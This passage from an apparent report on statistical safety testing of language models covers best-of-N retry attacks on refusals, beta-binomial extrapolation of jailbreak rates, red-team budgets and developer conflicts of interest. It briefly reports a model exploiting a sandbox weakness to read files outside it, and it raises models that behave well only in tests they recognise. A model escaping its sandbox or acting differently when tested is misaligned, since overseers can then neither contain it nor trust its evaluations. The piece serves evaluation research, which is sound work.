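After a refusal, an attacker can send the request again, so the chance of at least one failure in *N* attempts may matter more than the failure rate. If each answer to a request fails with probability θ, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − θ)^*N*. The average of this chance over all requests depends on how θ varies from one request to another. The table uses the beta-binomial model with an average failure rate of 0.2%.

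| Correlation between answers to the same request | One attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Models with the same average failure rate can differ greatly in how well they resist repeated attempts. When failures are concentrated in a few requests, an attacker gains almost nothing by retrying most of the others. But an attacker who can also choose the request could pick one on which the model often fails, and the average failure rate would then be the wrong measure.

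Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, an older open-weight model. Their AI grader found no failures when the model answered each request once, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one failure for half of the requests. Some of those failures may be false positives, because a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag at least one in a set of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time.

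Sampling thousands of answers to every request is expensive if the grading is. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate from a smaller number. They assume that θ follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, so the average chance that a request survives all *N* attempts is

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)],

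where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *N*, this chance shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α). If a share *S*ₙ of requests has failed at least once after *n* attempts, the predicted share after *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *S*ₙ)(*n*/*N*)^α.

The evaluator estimates α from the number of failures among the *n* answers to each request. For example, if 40% of requests have failed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. From the same starting point, the predicted percentage grows faster when α is larger, although one passage in the paper has this reversed.

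The researchers tested the method on 159 requests, with 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would fail within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points when they treated each request's observed failure rate as exact, a shortcut that also did badly in Tironi and colleagues' tests.

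That success may not carry over to the developer's model. The tests used two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and at least 72% of requests failed within 1,000 attempts in every combination. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution did not fit a later set of results, in which many requests never failed. If no request has failed, the developer cannot estimate α. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a skilled attacker learns from each refusal.

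A simulation can therefore include retries, but not attacks that nobody has thought of. To find those, the developer needs red-team campaigns, preferably with a fixed budget so that results for different models are comparable. Anthropic allows its automated attacker 400 calls to the model and runs the evaluation eight times per model. If all eight runs failed at a given task, the attacker's chance of success per run would still have a 95% upper bound of 31%.

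### Cheap answers and scarce expertise

Researchers keep trials small because patients bear the risks and are expensive to recruit and follow. Neither reason applies to sampling another answer from a model. If the developer already has the prompts and grading is cheap, it has little reason to settle for medicine's customary error rates. Replacing the 628-prompt test with one that has 1,157 prompts and allows four failures cuts the chance of a false pass from 5% to 1%. The larger test has a 91% chance of passing a model with a 0.2% failure rate.

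But testing isn't always harmless. An outside partner of Anthropic saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Distinct prompts, expert time and human labels remain scarce. The outside team that tried to get exploits from Claude Fable 5.1 spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Someone then had to read the transcripts of the 11 possible breaks it reported. The requests in such an exercise cost almost nothing compared with the people who plan the attacks and judge the results.

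The developer's simulation should therefore minimise the cost of prompts, expert hours and labels, and treat answers as nearly free. For harms rarer than the limit Kaur calculated, cheap answers don't help because independent prompts run out first.

### Who runs the test

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own drugs, but they usually follow a fixed protocol, and in many large trials an independent committee monitors the data. AI developers often write the prompts, choose the grader, run the test and decide on release themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 in-house, with outside testers in some areas.

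The tests also change between releases. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a test of influence operations that counts partial help as harmful. It also removed two tasks from its automated attack test, added seven and upgraded a grader, then reran three older models on the new version. Rerunning the older models keeps the models comparable, but a fixed threshold, such as a 1% failure rate, is still a different standard on the new test than on the old one.

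Small decisions made after the results arrive can greatly increase the chance of a false pass. Suppose the 628-prompt test produces three failures, and the developer decides that one answer was too vague to count. If the developer would always find such a reason, the test in effect allows three failures instead of two, and the chance of a false pass is 12.7% instead of 5.0%. A simulation could include this rule if the developer wrote it down beforehand, but people rarely plan such exceptions.

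Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, detectable rates, sampling strategy and decision rules before deciding on release. Williams and colleagues showed that a developer can do something similar, since they registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 and reported the hypothesis that failed. Kaur also wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test's design can support the developer's claim, because better methods don't remove the developer's conflict of interest. An outside body that held the prompts and graded the answers would remove many opportunities for the developer to make convenient exceptions, as long as the developer couldn't choose among several such bodies after seeing their results.

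### What a simulation can and cannot absorb

| Difference from a patient trial | What a simulation can include | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| People write the prompts | A limit on how much the test mix differs from real requests | Kinds of request that nobody wrote |
| One model, which keeps changing | Random changes in the failure rate between versions | The effect of an update that doesn't exist yet |
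| The model may recognise the test | An assumed recognition rate and its effect on failures | Evidence about a model that behaves well in every test it recognises |
| Attackers retry | The chance of at least one failure in *N* attempts | The failure rate of requests that have never failed |
| Attackers adapt | Campaigns with assumed skill and time limits | New methods of attack |
| Answers are cheap | The best division of money between prompts, experts and labels | More independent prompts or expert hours |
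| The developer runs the test | Any stopping rule, retest or exception written down beforehand | Protection against unrecorded choices |
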